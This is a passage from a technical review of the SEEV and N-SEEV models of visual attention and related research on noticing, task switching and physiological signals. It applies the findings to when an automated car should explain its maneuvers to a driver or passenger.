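In MIDAS, the software that Gore and colleagues extended, the analyst rates the salience of each event rather than each display, from 1 for a change that adds no brightness to 4 for repeated flashing. Once the simulated pilot has looked at the display and detected the event, the event no longer makes the pilot more likely to look there. Effort is the angle between the current point of gaze and the next area, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. For a driver looking at the road ahead, a phone 45 degrees away scores 0.5.

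Expectancy is harder to measure because it is in the operator's head. Applications of SEEV instead use the rate of events, or bandwidth, assuming that experienced operators have learned it. This rate includes only changes the operator can't predict. During a steady descent, the altimeter moves continuously, but the pilot knows how it will move, so Gore and colleagues give it a bandwidth of zero.

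An area's value depends on the tasks it supports. In one worked example, the analyst gives collision avoidance an importance of 0.8 and maintaining speed and heading an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to collision avoidance and 0.1 to speed and heading, so its value is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The navigation display is relevant only to speed and heading, at 0.4, so its value is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

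Value depends on a person's task, so a single set of values cannot describe both an operator and a passenger. The road has high value for a driver who must supervise the car, because the driver's main task depends on it. A passenger watching a film has no such task, so the road has much less value for them, even from the same seat and in the same traffic.

### Adding or multiplying

Gore and colleagues write the model as a weighted sum:

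$$P(A) = s\,S - e_f\,EF + e_x\,EX + v\,V$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability of attending to area $A$. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, where $S$ is its salience, $EF$ the effort of looking there, $EX$ expectancy and $V$ value. The lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property controls the person's attention. If $s$ is zero, for instance, flashing lights don't draw the person's eyes. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking.

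Some driving studies multiply expectancy by value. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, use this version:

$$P(A) = S \times EX \times (R \times P_r) - EF$$

Value is now the product of relevance, $R$, and priority, $P_r$. Relevance is how much the area matters to a task, and priority is how much the task matters.

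The two formulas give different predictions for areas that are important but rarely change. Value alone can attract glances in the sum, but an expectancy of zero cancels any value in the product, so the altimeter in a steady descent would get no attention. The product matches the idea of expected value, which multiplies the worth of a piece of information by the chance of getting it, but pilots do check instruments they expect to be steady. Analysts can avoid this problem by giving every area an expectancy of at least 1.

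Many studies drop salience and effort from the model. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, explain that this EV version can serve as a standard for good scanning, because experts should look where important new information is likely rather than at whatever is bright or close. Earlier studies they cite found that adding effort, or both salience and effort, did not improve predictions for experts.

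The effort of moving the eyes affected glance rates when Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 university students. The rates closely resembled the original results, and they were closer to the sampling theorem's predictions when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than at the edges. The students had only a 20-second familiarization trial, so extensive practice might reduce the effect.

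Although both formulas use the symbol $P$, their raw results are not yet probabilities. In MIDAS, salience can reach 4 while the other terms stop at 1, so the total can exceed 1. An area that is hard to reach and holds nothing of interest gets a negative score. To turn scores into shares of attention, the analyst has to normalise them, which means dividing each score by the sum of all the scores. For the EV version, the share of area $i$ is

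$$\text{share}_i = \frac{EX_i \times V_i}{\sum_j EX_j \times V_j}$$

where the sum in the denominator covers every area in the model. This assumes that the person is always looking at one of the listed areas.

### A worked example

Analysts rarely have exact measurements of expectancy and value, so they often rank the areas instead. The usual method, the lowest ordinal algorithm, assigns the smallest whole numbers that keep the areas in the right order. The order can come from experts or a survey of operators.

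Suppose a driver is supervising a partly automated car that has a display for explanations, with a phone within reach. For simplicity, every area has a salience of 1 and an effort of 0. The road ranks highest on both expectancy and value. The phone changes more often than the display but matters less.

| Area | Expectancy × value | Share | After raising the display's value | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
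| Road | 3 × 3 = 9 | 69% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 64% |
| Phone | 2 × 1 = 2 | 15% | 2 × 1 = 2 | 14% |
| Explanation display | 1 × 2 = 2 | 15% | 1 × 3 = 3 | 21% |

The original scores add up to 13, so the road's share is 9/13, or 69%. That is about 42 seconds of every minute.

Now suppose the designers start using the display to show the reasons for takeover requests. This makes the display more important to the driver, so its value rises from 2 to 3 and the scores add up to 14. The driver's predicted share of time looking at the road falls to 64%, about three seconds less per minute, even though nothing about the road has changed, because the shares must add up to 100%.

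If the display also shows explanations more often, its expectancy might rise to 2. Its score would then be 6 out of 17, or 35%, and the road's share would drop to 53%. The model therefore predicts that drivers who often get explanations on a screen will look at the road less, even between messages, because they have learned that there may be something new to read.

The exact percentages are unreliable because ranks give only an order. An analyst who thought the road changed far more often than the phone might rank the road's expectancy 5 instead of 3. The order would stay the same, but the road's original share would rise from 69% to 79%. The shares also depend on the formula. If the analyst adds the original ranks with equal weights instead of multiplying them, the road scores 6 and the other two areas 3 each, so the predicted shares become 50%, 25% and 25%.

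### How well the predictions fit

In *Modeling Drivers' Visual Attention Allocation While Interacting With In-Vehicle Technologies* (2006), Horrey, Wickens and Consalus ran two simulator experiments in which people drove while using an in-car device. They varied how often relevant information changed and, in one experiment, which task had priority. The SEEV model accounted for about 95% of the variance in where drivers looked. Cassavaugh and colleagues report that the fit became much worse when Horrey and colleagues replaced the model's parameters with random ones.

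This was a fairly easy test because the model had only two areas, the device and the outside world. A driver not looking at one is nearly always looking at the other, so the model had to predict little more than one number per condition.

The experiments also showed that drivers can take in some information without looking straight at it. Drivers looked at the device more when its information changed more often, as SEEV predicts, but they did not look at the road more when lane keeping became more demanding, apparently because they could follow the lane with peripheral vision. A model of glances can therefore underestimate how much a driver knows about the road.

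The test most relevant to people supervising automation used pilots in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and observed distribution of attention, which means the model explained about 72% of the variance ($R^2$). This is lower than the 94% for the 12 pilots in the 2003 study but still good for a model with so few terms. The same paper covers N-SEEV, an extension that predicts whether people notice new events.

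Driving experience seems to make people's glances more predictable. *Comparison of Novice and Experienced Drivers Using the SEEV Model* (Bos, Ruscio and colleagues, 2015) compared eight drivers who averaged 13.5 years' experience with ten who averaged 2.5 years. Each drove about 18 kilometres in a simulator, through seven intersections. The study's simple model had three areas: the road ahead, the dashboard and everything else. The ranks for relevance, priority and expectancy were 3, 3 and 3 for the road, 2, 1 and 1 for the dashboard, and 1, 2 and 2 for the rest. Multiplying each area's ranks gives scores of 27, 2 and 4, which correspond to predicted shares of 82%, 6% and 12%.

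The model explained 88% of the variance for the experienced drivers and 30% for the novices. The two groups' regression slopes also differed significantly (F(1, 16) = 5.28, p < .05). A system that used SEEV to estimate where its driver was looking would therefore tend to be wrong more often with beginners, who may need explanations most. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because Cassavaugh and colleagues had earlier reported 75% for the same eight experienced drivers, using the same ranks. The later paper does not explain why the figures differ.

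$R^2$ can also be high when the predicted percentages are wrong, because it measures how closely the observed shares follow a straight line when plotted against the predicted ones, whatever the slope of the line. If drivers had looked ahead only 58% of the time, with the rest divided in the right proportions between the dashboard and other areas, $R^2$ could still have been 1. Someone who wants to know whether drivers are watching the road enough needs the percentage itself.

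The model failed to predict attention to individual objects. Cassavaugh and colleagues treated each vehicle, traffic light and sign near an intersection as a separate area, and divided each crossing into seven three-second periods. They based the ranks on a survey in which experienced drivers rated pictures of the objects. On average, the SEEV model's $R^2$ was 0.034, while a model with random parameters reached 0.062. Bos and colleagues got similar results for novices, with 0.031 for the SEEV model and 0.070 for the random one.

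One of these three-second periods was similar to the stop at a green light, with an ambulance in view and the traffic light green. The survey gave the ambulance a relevance of 1, a priority of 4 and an expectancy of 3, for a score of 12. The road ahead scored 8, the green light 3 and a speed limit sign 1. The ambulance has half of the total score, so the model predicts that it will get half of the driver's attention. But across the experiment, most drivers spent little or no time looking at the objects that the researchers had marked as potentially important.

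Cassavaugh and colleagues suggest that drivers could tell from a brief look that a vehicle was no threat, and so had no reason to look again. They recommend adding each vehicle's position, speed and path to the model, since a vehicle on a collision course should attract more attention than one that is merely crossing. The survey may also have been inaccurate, because people cannot always report what holds their attention.

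This failure matters for explanation timing because whether a car should mention an ambulance depends on whether the driver has seen that particular vehicle in the last few seconds. SEEV's good results come mostly from predicting attention to large, fixed areas over long periods.

Schriver and Rantanen (2007), in *Evaluation of the SEEV Model of Visual Attention Allocation in ATC Applications*, discuss the challenges that uncertainty, time pressure and workload pose for applying the model to air traffic controllers. Remote supervisors of automated vehicles may face similar conditions, so even if the model accurately predicts where pilots look, it may not do so for these supervisors.

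### Expectancy that changes with events

In most of these studies, the analyst sets expectancy in advance and keeps it fixed for a whole drive or phase of flight, although people adjust faster than that. Senders already doubted that anyone looks at a dial on a regular schedule regardless of its reading, but researchers in the 1960s could not record eye and pointer movements in sync. Eisma and colleagues could, and found that the chance of looking at a dial depended on the pointer's current angle and speed. A pointer close to its limit is worth another look soon, even if it usually moves slowly.

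Wortelen, Baumann and Lüdtke (2013), in *Dynamic Simulation and Prediction of Drivers' Attention Distribution*, made expectancy adapt to events. Their Adaptive Information Expectancy model is part of a simulated driver with several goals, such as staying in lane and handling a task on a screen. During the simulation, the model records how often each goal yields new information that the driver has to deal with. It derives expectancy from this record, so the analyst does not have to estimate it. A goal that has recently produced a lot of new information attracts more attention.

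For example, suppose a navigation display changes every 30 seconds on a motorway and every five seconds in town. If the ranks are fixed, the analyst has to notice the difference and write a separate set of ranks for each setting. An adaptive model learns the sixfold increase from the events after the simulated driver has spent some time in town.

The same mechanism would apply to explanations. After a display has been silent for an hour, the driver has learned to expect nothing from it, so expectancy is low when an important message appears there. The message would then need salience, such as a flash or a sound, to be noticed. Frequent trivial messages would keep expectancy high, but the driver would look at the road less.

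Learning from events replaces only one of the analyst's judgements. The analyst still has to decide how much each goal is worth, and the simulation is only as good as the events in it. A model that learns from past events also reacts late to a sudden change, such as the first pedestrian to step out on a quiet street.

### Good scanning and awareness

If SEEV describes how experts should look around, people whose glances match it more closely might know more about what is happening. Wickens and colleagues proposed this link in their Attention-Situation Awareness model. In this model, SEEV determines what a person perceives, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and a separate "belief" module combines these perceptions into the other two, comprehension and projection.

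Grundgeiger and colleagues tested the link with 61 anaesthetists, 30 junior and 31 senior, who wore eye trackers while they anaesthetised a simulated patient. Like drivers supervising automation, the anaesthetists had to act on what they saw. The researchers divided the room into four groups of areas: the patient, the monitoring equipment, the documents, and the medication and other equipment. Three experts supplied the numbers for the EV version of the model.

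The procedure had five phases, the last of which was placing a breathing tube in the patient's windpipe. During this phase, the patient's heart rate suddenly fell from 74 to 51 beats per minute and the anaesthetic machine gave an alarm. For most participants, there were also less important events, such as an operating light going out. Right after the procedure, the anaesthetists answered 13 questions about what had happened, the patient's condition and what to expect next.

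Across all five phases, the model predicted the average division of glances well (r = .78). The correlation between each person's fit and what that person knew was much weaker:

| Measure of awareness | Fit over all phases | Fit while placing the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical events noticed (level 1) | .217 (p = .094) | .255 (p = .047) |
| Other events in the room | .159 (p = .270) | .059 (p = .685) |
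| Both kinds of event | .293 (p = .039) | .154 (p = .285) |

Grundgeiger and colleagues conclude that SEEV fit can serve as a measure of level 1 awareness, but the support for this is weak. Only two of the six correlations are significant, both narrowly, and the researchers did not report a correction for multiple tests. Fit had a correlation of .255 with level 1 scores, so it accounted for only about 6.5% of the differences in them. A simpler measure, the share of time spent looking at the monitoring equipment, correlated with them just as strongly (.257).

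Model fit was an even weaker indicator of the higher levels of awareness. An expert who did not know the anaesthetists' backgrounds read all their answers and judged that 16 of the 61 understood the patient's state overall. The average fit for these 16 did not differ significantly from that of the others, either over all phases (.731 against .718, p = .531) or while placing the tube (.829 against .821, p = .162).

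The study could have missed a stronger link. Each participant answered only one set of questions, and everyone looked around in similar ways while placing the tube. Individual fits ranged only from .80 to .89, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Some participants may also have heard the falling heart rate or the alarm, and SEEV does not account for hearing.

Still, scanning that was good by the model's standard coincided with poor awareness. While placing the tube, the anaesthetists spent more than 90% of their time looking at the patient and about 0.5% at the monitoring equipment. Their scanning fitted the model well on average (.82), but only 13 of the 61 noticed the drop in heart rate.

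Glances may be more closely related to how well people do a task than to what they can report afterwards. In the dial experiment with 86 students, the researchers also stopped to ask questions about the dials. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, found that eye movements predicted participants' detection of crossings significantly better than their answers did. Grundgeiger and colleagues report that glances at the relevant area correlated .31 with performance but only .10 with the answers. Watching six dials is much simpler than driving, so the link between glances and performance may be weaker on the road.

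### What a share of attention leaves out

*Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) describes SEEV's output as the "steady-state distribution of attention", meaning the long-run average. In the worked example, the explanation display gets 15% of the driver's visual attention, or about nine seconds per minute. This could be nine glances of one second each or three glances of three seconds each, and the driver could be looking anywhere when a particular message appears. This average is therefore not enough for a system to choose between giving an explanation now and giving it in two seconds.

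A glance also does not guarantee comprehension. Eisma uses gaze as evidence of thought, based on an assumption from Just and Carpenter's work that people process what they are looking at almost immediately. This is often reasonable, but a driver can look at an ambulance while thinking about a meeting. Even a driver who recognizes the ambulance may not realize that the car is about to stop for it.

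The direction of gaze also does not show whether a person is ready for a message. A driver on an empty motorway and a driver merging into heavy traffic may both spend 69% of their time looking at the road. The first can probably listen to a full sentence, but the second may have no capacity left for it.

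## Whether a message is noticed and taken in

Suppose the car at the green light explains itself by showing the text "Stopping for emergency vehicle" on the dashboard. To benefit, the driver has to notice the text, look away from the junction to read it, understand that it explains the coming stop, and remember it until the car brakes. The driver may never glance at the dashboard, or may see that something has appeared but ignore it because a cyclist is alongside. A driver who reads the text may take it for general traffic news and still expect the car to go. A driver who understands it may forget it before the car stops, as the passengers did in the original example.

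Most of the research concerns the first step, noticing. In a 1996 study of lapses in situation awareness in aviation, Jones and Endsley found that most began with a failure to notice or perceive something, rather than a failure to understand it or to predict what would follow (cited in Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*). People often miss changes that they don't expect, that don't stand out, or that happen away from where they are looking, which psychologists call change blindness.

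### How N-SEEV works

SEEV predicts how people divide their gaze over minutes. N-SEEV uses the same simulated eye movements to predict whether, and how soon, a person notices one new event:

1. The analyst gives each area of interest its SEEV values. A simulated eye then moves among the areas, fixating (resting on) two points per second.
2. At some moment, the analyst adds an event, such as a warning light coming on. The event has its own salience, expectancy and value. Its salience comes from a separate model of how strongly each part of a scene stands out, which the developers extended to cover sudden changes.
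3. The event now competes with the other areas for each new fixation. It is more likely to win if it is salient, expected, important and close to the current point of gaze.
4. When the eye lands on the event, the model counts the event as noticed and records the time. If this takes more than 7.5 seconds, the model counts it as missed.
5. The eye may be anywhere when the event begins, so the analyst runs the simulation many times, for example 1,000. The share of runs that end in a miss is the predicted miss rate.

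The central prediction in *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) is the number of eye movements a person needs to look directly at a new signal. The model therefore treats looking at a signal as noticing it, although people sometimes look at a signal without noticing it.

### A worked example

The way the chances add up is easier to see if each fixation has the same chance, $p$, of landing on the message. The probability that the driver has noticed it after $n$ fixations is then

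$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Here $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that every fixation so far has missed. If $p$ is 10%, the driver has a 19% chance of noticing the message in the first second, which contains two fixations. The table shows this assumed value of $p$ and two others, one for a message that is harder to notice and one for an easier one.

| Chance per fixation | Noticed within 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 7 s |
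|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 77% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% | 99% |

In N-SEEV, the chance of noticing a message changes as the eyes move. Suppose it is 20% per fixation while the driver watches the road just above the display, and 2% while the driver reads a phone. If the driver reads the phone for two seconds after the message appears and then watches the road for two seconds, the chance of having noticed the message is 8% after two seconds and 62% after four. If the driver watches the road first, the chance is 59% after two seconds and the same 62% after four.

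Two drivers who each divide their gaze equally between the phone and the road have the same averages in SEEV. But if the car brakes two seconds after the message appears, the driver who was watching the road will probably know why, and the one who was looking at the phone almost certainly won't.

The formula also assumes that earlier misses don't change the chance of noticing a message at the next fixation. But someone who has missed a message for four seconds may be absorbed in something else, and so less likely to notice it in the next four seconds than in the first four.

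### Pilots who missed unexpected events

To find out how often operators miss unexpected events, Wickens and colleagues searched for experiments in realistic flight simulators that included such events, for example another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light on the instrument panel. They found 34 suitable studies, 25 of which gave enough detail for the main analysis. The pilots had to fly or taxi the aircraft, so missing an event could matter. On average, they missed 32% of the events.

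Wickens and colleagues separated the first abnormal event in an experiment (a "black swan") from later ones ("gray swans"), which came after the pilot had learned that things could go wrong.

| Where the event was | Missed when it was the first | Missed when it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| In the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed events outside the window about half as often after an earlier event. If they made 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds, as N-SEEV assumes, the simple formula converts these miss rates to a chance of noticing of about 4.5% per fixation for a first event and 9.3% for a later one. For events inside the cockpit, expectancy made no difference. This surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspect that the two sets of studies also differed in other ways.

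Some displays made pilots more likely to miss events outside the aircraft. A highway-in-the-sky display shows the planned route as a three-dimensional path. Pilots using one missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without one (χ² = 7.01, p < .01). Even a head-up display, which puts flight information in the pilot's forward view, raised the miss rate for outside events from 27% to 36%. A car that explains itself with a detailed moving picture of the traffic might also make a supervising driver more likely to miss events outside, even if the picture is on the windscreen.

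Pilots missed fewer events while taxiing (20%) than on approach (39%) or in cruise (47%), perhaps because they are more vigilant near an airport. If drivers behave the same way, they may be most likely to miss a silent message on a quiet motorway, where they have the most time to read it.

*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) is a conference version of the analysis, with 35 studies. It has the same 50% and 23% for events outside the window, but its results on location contradict the journal paper's. Its miss rates are 55% outside and 19% in the cockpit, while the journal paper's are 29% and 39%. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues conclude that pilots generally detect rare events better in the forward view, although their conference figures show the opposite. The effect of expectancy outside the window is therefore much better established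 than any general advantage of one location.

### How well N-SEEV predicted the misses

Both papers used N-SEEV to predict miss rates for six conditions, which differed in whether the event was outside or in the cockpit, whether it was the first or a later event, and whether the pilot flew with a highway-in-the-sky display. The predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.72 in the conference paper and 0.73 in the journal paper. In the journal paper, every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within seven.

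This evidence is encouraging but not strong. With six points, a correlation of 0.73 has a p-value of about 0.10. The conditions overlap, since later events outside the window belong to two of the three comparisons. The test was also not fully independent of the data. Wickens and colleagues say they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it best fit both an earlier experiment and the miss rates they were trying to predict.

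The model also underestimated the effect of surprise. To simulate a first event, the researchers lowered its expectancy from 0.2 to 0, a small change on a scale that runs to 1. They suggest that a first failure may be a different kind of event from later ones, because until then the pilot hasn't considered that anything could go wrong. Similarly, the first time a car shows an explanation on its screen, the driver may not have considered that it could.

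Wickens and colleagues then predicted miss rates for cockpits that did not yet exist. In one scenario, pilots receive taxi instructions as text during the approach, and the model predicts that they would miss 57% of surprising, inconspicuous events on the text display. In another, pilots use a display to keep their distance from other aircraft. The journal paper predicts that they would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure, which the researchers simulated by narrowing the field of view. These are only predictions, but they suggest that an operator handling one problem could easily miss a written message about another.

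### Alerts in unexpected places

The experiment used to choose N-SEEV's settings is closer to the problem of explanations. In 2004, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter tested whether people noticed changes in simulated flight mode annunciators, small indicators that show what the autopilot is currently doing and so give "how" information without a reason. Wickens and colleagues report that N-SEEV's results correlated above 0.95 with the differences between conditions in noticing time and accuracy. However, they had run the model repeatedly to find the settings that best fitted these data, so the correlations show that it can reproduce the data but not that it could have predicted them.

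In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) developed the model further and reported that it accurately predicted how misses and response times changed with the alert's color similarity, its distance from the center of vision and moving clutter on the display. However, according to Steelman-Allen (2011) in *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, the alert data again came from the 2004 experiment, so the model was not tested on new alerts.

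*Great expectations* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2013) reports new data. Participants did a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at the edges of the display, where some locations had frequent alerts and others had rare ones. At the locations where alerts were rare, participants missed more of them and took longer to detect the ones they noticed. Clutter and distance from the center of the display also impaired detection more at those locations. The model predicted each of these effects and how they combined.

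In a related experiment, Donk, van Heusden and Olivers (2024, *Retinal eccentricity modulates saliency-driven but not relevance-driven visual selection*) asked people to make a single eye movement to a target they knew in advance. Distance from the center of vision changed how much conspicuous objects drew their eyes, but not how much relevant ones did. Knowing what to look for may therefore make up for a target's poor position on the display.

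These results favor showing explanations in a fixed, familiar place. A driver who has learned that the reason for a maneuver always appears in the same corner can find it with little prompting. For a critical message that people rarely see, Steelman-Allen recommends a position close to the main display and away from other moving items.

### Speech and the current task

People can notice speech while looking elsewhere, and a driver can listen to an explanation while watching the road. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a study of partially automated driving, researchers added spoken versions of the text on roadside message signs. They conclude that the sound helped drivers process the messages and stay alert on a monotonous drive.

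The drawback of using sound is that people can't look away from it. According to the theory of auditory preemption, a sudden sound pulls attention away from whatever the person was doing. The competing theory of multiple resources holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate capacities, so a spoken message should disturb a visual task less than a written one.

Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, ran four experiments that bear on both theories. Participants had to respond to possible collisions on a cockpit traffic display, with help from an automated alert that was either a voice or a change of color. Meanwhile, they did a second task:

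- In the first two experiments they did a visual tracking task. Voice alerts made them more accurate at judging collisions in both. In one experiment tracking got worse with the voice, as preemption predicts, but in the other it got better with one type of alert.
- In the third they did mental arithmetic with numbers they heard. This time they judged collisions more accurately with the color alerts.
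- In the fourth they saw the numbers instead, and it made no difference to the arithmetic whether the alert was a voice or a color.

The results only partly support preemption. They show more clearly that voice alerts can disrupt someone who is already using words they have heard. Participants got 85.6% of the arithmetic right when they heard the numbers and 97.6% when they saw them. With spoken numbers, voice alerts were more disruptive the later they came in the calculation, when participants had more to remember, and performance on both tasks got worse. A driver watching the road in silence can probably take in a spoken explanation easily, but text might work better for a driver following directions over the phone.

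People can also fail to hear an audible sound, which researchers call inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 28 pilots made two simulated landings, each with an auditory alarm. When nothing else was wrong, all of them noticed it. When they were also coping with a dangerous windshear (a sudden change in the wind), 11 of them, or 39%, neither reported the alarm nor reacted to it properly.

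Only three of these 11 had made the easier landing first and heard the alarm there. Familiarity therefore seems to help with sounds as well as sights, and a car could play an important message once before the driver needs it. The kind of sound may matter too. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports an advantage for harsh-sounding alarms under high workload. A spoken explanation could follow such an alarm, although that would be excessive for a message about a small change of speed.

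### Switching to the message

A person who notices a message may still carry on with what they were doing. In 1972 the crew of an airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. The autopilot had disengaged unintentionally, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades despite a low-altitude alert.

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) presents a model, called Strategic Task Overload Management, of how people choose between tasks when they have more than they can do at once. At each step, the person either stays with the current task or switches to a waiting one. The model adapts SEEV from places to tasks, so a waiting task is more attractive if it is easier, more salient, more important or more interesting.

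The model draws on 31 experiments, but they support some parts of it much better than others:

| Influence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staying with the current task | People stayed about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58–62%), from 25 estimates |
| Ease | People chose the easier task 63% of the time (plus or minus 5 points), from 11 experiments |
| Salience | Sound had a 12% advantage over a visual signal, which the researchers inferred from switching times |
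| Importance | Three studies, with mixed or small effects on the choice itself |
| Interest | One direct study, in which people chose between search databases |

The 60% figure may not apply to drivers. In many of the experiments, researchers told participants to do two tasks equally often and in random order, so a person who followed the instructions would have stayed on the same task 50% of the time. A driver in the middle of an email has no such instruction and may stay much longer. Many of the experiments also prevented people from combining tasks but didn't really overload them, and none of the figures measures how long a driver would take to turn to an explanation.

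The direction of the effects is still useful. A long or complicated explanation is harder to process than a short one, so overloaded operators are more likely to put it off, even though they may be the ones who most need to know what the automation is doing. They are more likely to take in "Obstacle ahead" than a full account of what the sensors detected.

Salience can also override importance. In later experiments with four competing tasks, participants favored a salient, easy task over one they rated more interesting and more important. A chime followed by a simple remark about the speed limit is also salient and easy to take in, and it could draw a driver away from checking a side street. Designers should therefore keep salient signals for messages that are worth an interruption. A system can also wait for a task boundary, when there is less to interrupt.

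### Understanding the message and returning to the road

After turning to a message, the person has to understand it and predict what will happen next. These are the second and third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. St. John and Smallman (2006) point out in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that a failure at either level can delay or prevent a suitable response.

The situation also keeps changing while the person attends to the message. St. John and Smallman describe an experiment in which people monitoring aircraft on a map missed up to 48% of the significant changes that happened during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. But they missed 30% even when they were watching continuously, so the interruption accounts for only part of the problem. A driver who reads a sentence looks away for a few seconds at most and should miss less.

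People also tend to overestimate how well they detect changes, so a driver who looks up from the display may not realize there is anything to catch up on. St. John and Smallman recommend that computers keep track of changes and let the operator review them by importance. An automated car could likewise keep a short list of what it did while the driver was busy, and why. St. John and Smallman warn that ordinary chat is a poor model for this. Chat keeps a record, but each new message can be distracting, and the record rarely shows what matters most.

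### Remembering it until it is needed

The operator also has to remember an early explanation through any interruptions before the car acts. People can keep information in working memory by rehearsing it, but Colcombe cites a 2002 experiment by Monk and colleagues in which telling people to rehearse did not help when the interrupting task was demanding.

A visible reminder can help. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria cite a study of interruptions in a real workplace, in which tasks with a visual reminder had a 28% advantage over tasks without one. A car could speak the explanation once and leave a few words on the display until the maneuver is over, so that the driver could hear it without looking and check it later. The text would still draw some glances away from the road, so it should disappear once the reason no longer applies.

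### What noticing and forgetting mean for lead time

How long a person takes to notice a written explanation depends on where they are looking. In the worked example, if drivers have a 30% chance of noticing a message at each fixation, about three-quarters of them notice it within two seconds. At 10%, it takes seven seconds for the same share to notice it. That is the whole lead time in the Michigan experiment, so drivers who notice the text at the last moment have no time to read it. A visual explanation should therefore come earlier when the driver is looking far from the display.

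Showing a message earlier helps only up to a point. With a 5% chance of noticing it per fixation, 54% of drivers would notice the message before N-SEEV's 7.5-second limit, and the model doesn't count messages noticed later. Real drivers may still find a message that stays on the screen, but a designer would probably gain more by moving the text closer to the driver's line of sight or adding a sound. Speech needs less lead time because the listener doesn't have to find it, but the system still has to allow time to speak the sentence and for the listener to understand it.

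Experiments on collision warnings show that early messages help when the driver can act on them at once. Colcombe describes a 2002 study by Lee and colleagues of distracted drivers approaching a braking car. Early warnings led to 80% fewer collisions than no warning, and late warnings helped much less. These drivers could brake immediately, so they had nothing to remember. An explanation of a maneuver still 30 seconds away gives the driver nothing to do yet, and the earlier it comes, the more time the driver has to forget it.

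## Measuring attention and the need for an explanation during a task

How early a message should come depends on where the driver is looking, so a car could time its messages better if it measured attention during the drive. Cameras and wearable sensors can do this many times a second. Using the measurements to choose a good moment for an explanation is harder, partly because researchers have used them to predict three different things: where a person is looking, whether the person is open to an interruption, and whether the person wants an explanation.

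The stop at the green light shows that spare attention and the need for an explanation don't always occur together. A passenger staring at the empty junction has nothing else to do and wants to know why the car has stopped. A supervising driver checking the same junction for cyclists may want to know just as much, but has no attention to spare for an explanation. An eye tracker would give much the same reading for both. A passenger watching a film might be free to listen between scenes, but has no question because they haven't noticed the stop.

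### What the signals measure

The response times in this table are rough, typical values.

| Signal | What it measures | How fast it responds | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Several times a second | Thinking about something else; tracking errors |
| Head pose | Roughly where the person is facing | Within about half a second | Glances with the eyes alone; changes of posture |
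| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal | Peaks after one or two seconds | Light |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, through sweating | Starts to rise after one to three seconds | Heat, movement, speech, differences between people |
| Heart rate | Arousal and effort | Several seconds | Movement, speech, breathing, fitness |
| Current activity | What the person is doing | As soon as the activity changes | How absorbing the activity is at that moment |
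| Vehicle motion | What the car is doing | Almost at once | Whether the person expected the motion |

Gaze is the most specific of these signals. Head pose is a cheaper substitute because an ordinary camera can measure it. It captures large movements, such as looking up from a phone, but can miss glances made with the eyes alone, such as a driver checking the speedometer.

Pupil size is hard to use in a car because the light keeps changing. Hamid and colleagues recorded pupils widening by a fraction of a millimetre during silent events, and driving into a tunnel can easily have a larger effect. They used a virtual reality headset, which gives researchers much more control over brightness than they would have in a car.

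Skin conductance and heart rate can show that something has affected a person, but not what it was. Both also respond slowly. If a sudden stop startles a passenger, skin conductance starts to rise a second or more later, too late to explain the stop in advance. Sampling it more often doesn't help, because the delay is in the body. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying Explanation Needs* that an earlier attempt to detect the need for explanations from biometric data had some promising results, but that such data cannot yet be used to detect this need reliably.

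A system can recognize a person's current activity using cameras, pressure sensors in the seat, or the phone itself. But the same activity can take different amounts of attention, since someone using a phone may be idly scrolling or in the middle of a difficult email.

Vehicle motion is the easiest signal to record, because the car already measures its own speed, braking and steering. It contains no direct information about the person, but it can help predict when people want an explanation, because they mostly ask about stops, turns and other maneuvers.

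### Asking drivers "Is now a good time?"

In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) studied when drivers are open to an interruption. Sixty-three people drove a Toyota Prius for about 50 minutes on freeways, suburban roads and city streets. The researchers told them to imagine that the car wanted to give them some useful but non-critical information. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked "Is now a good time?" and the driver answered yes or no. The researchers collected 2,734 answers, about 43 per driver.

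Drivers preferred the car to speak when they were going straight at a steady speed or had stopped. They particularly disliked being spoken to during a maneuver or when they had gone off the route. A car can recognize most of these situations from its own motion and navigation data. But Semmens and colleagues found that other bad moments depended on the surroundings, so a system would need to recognize the scene outside to predict them.

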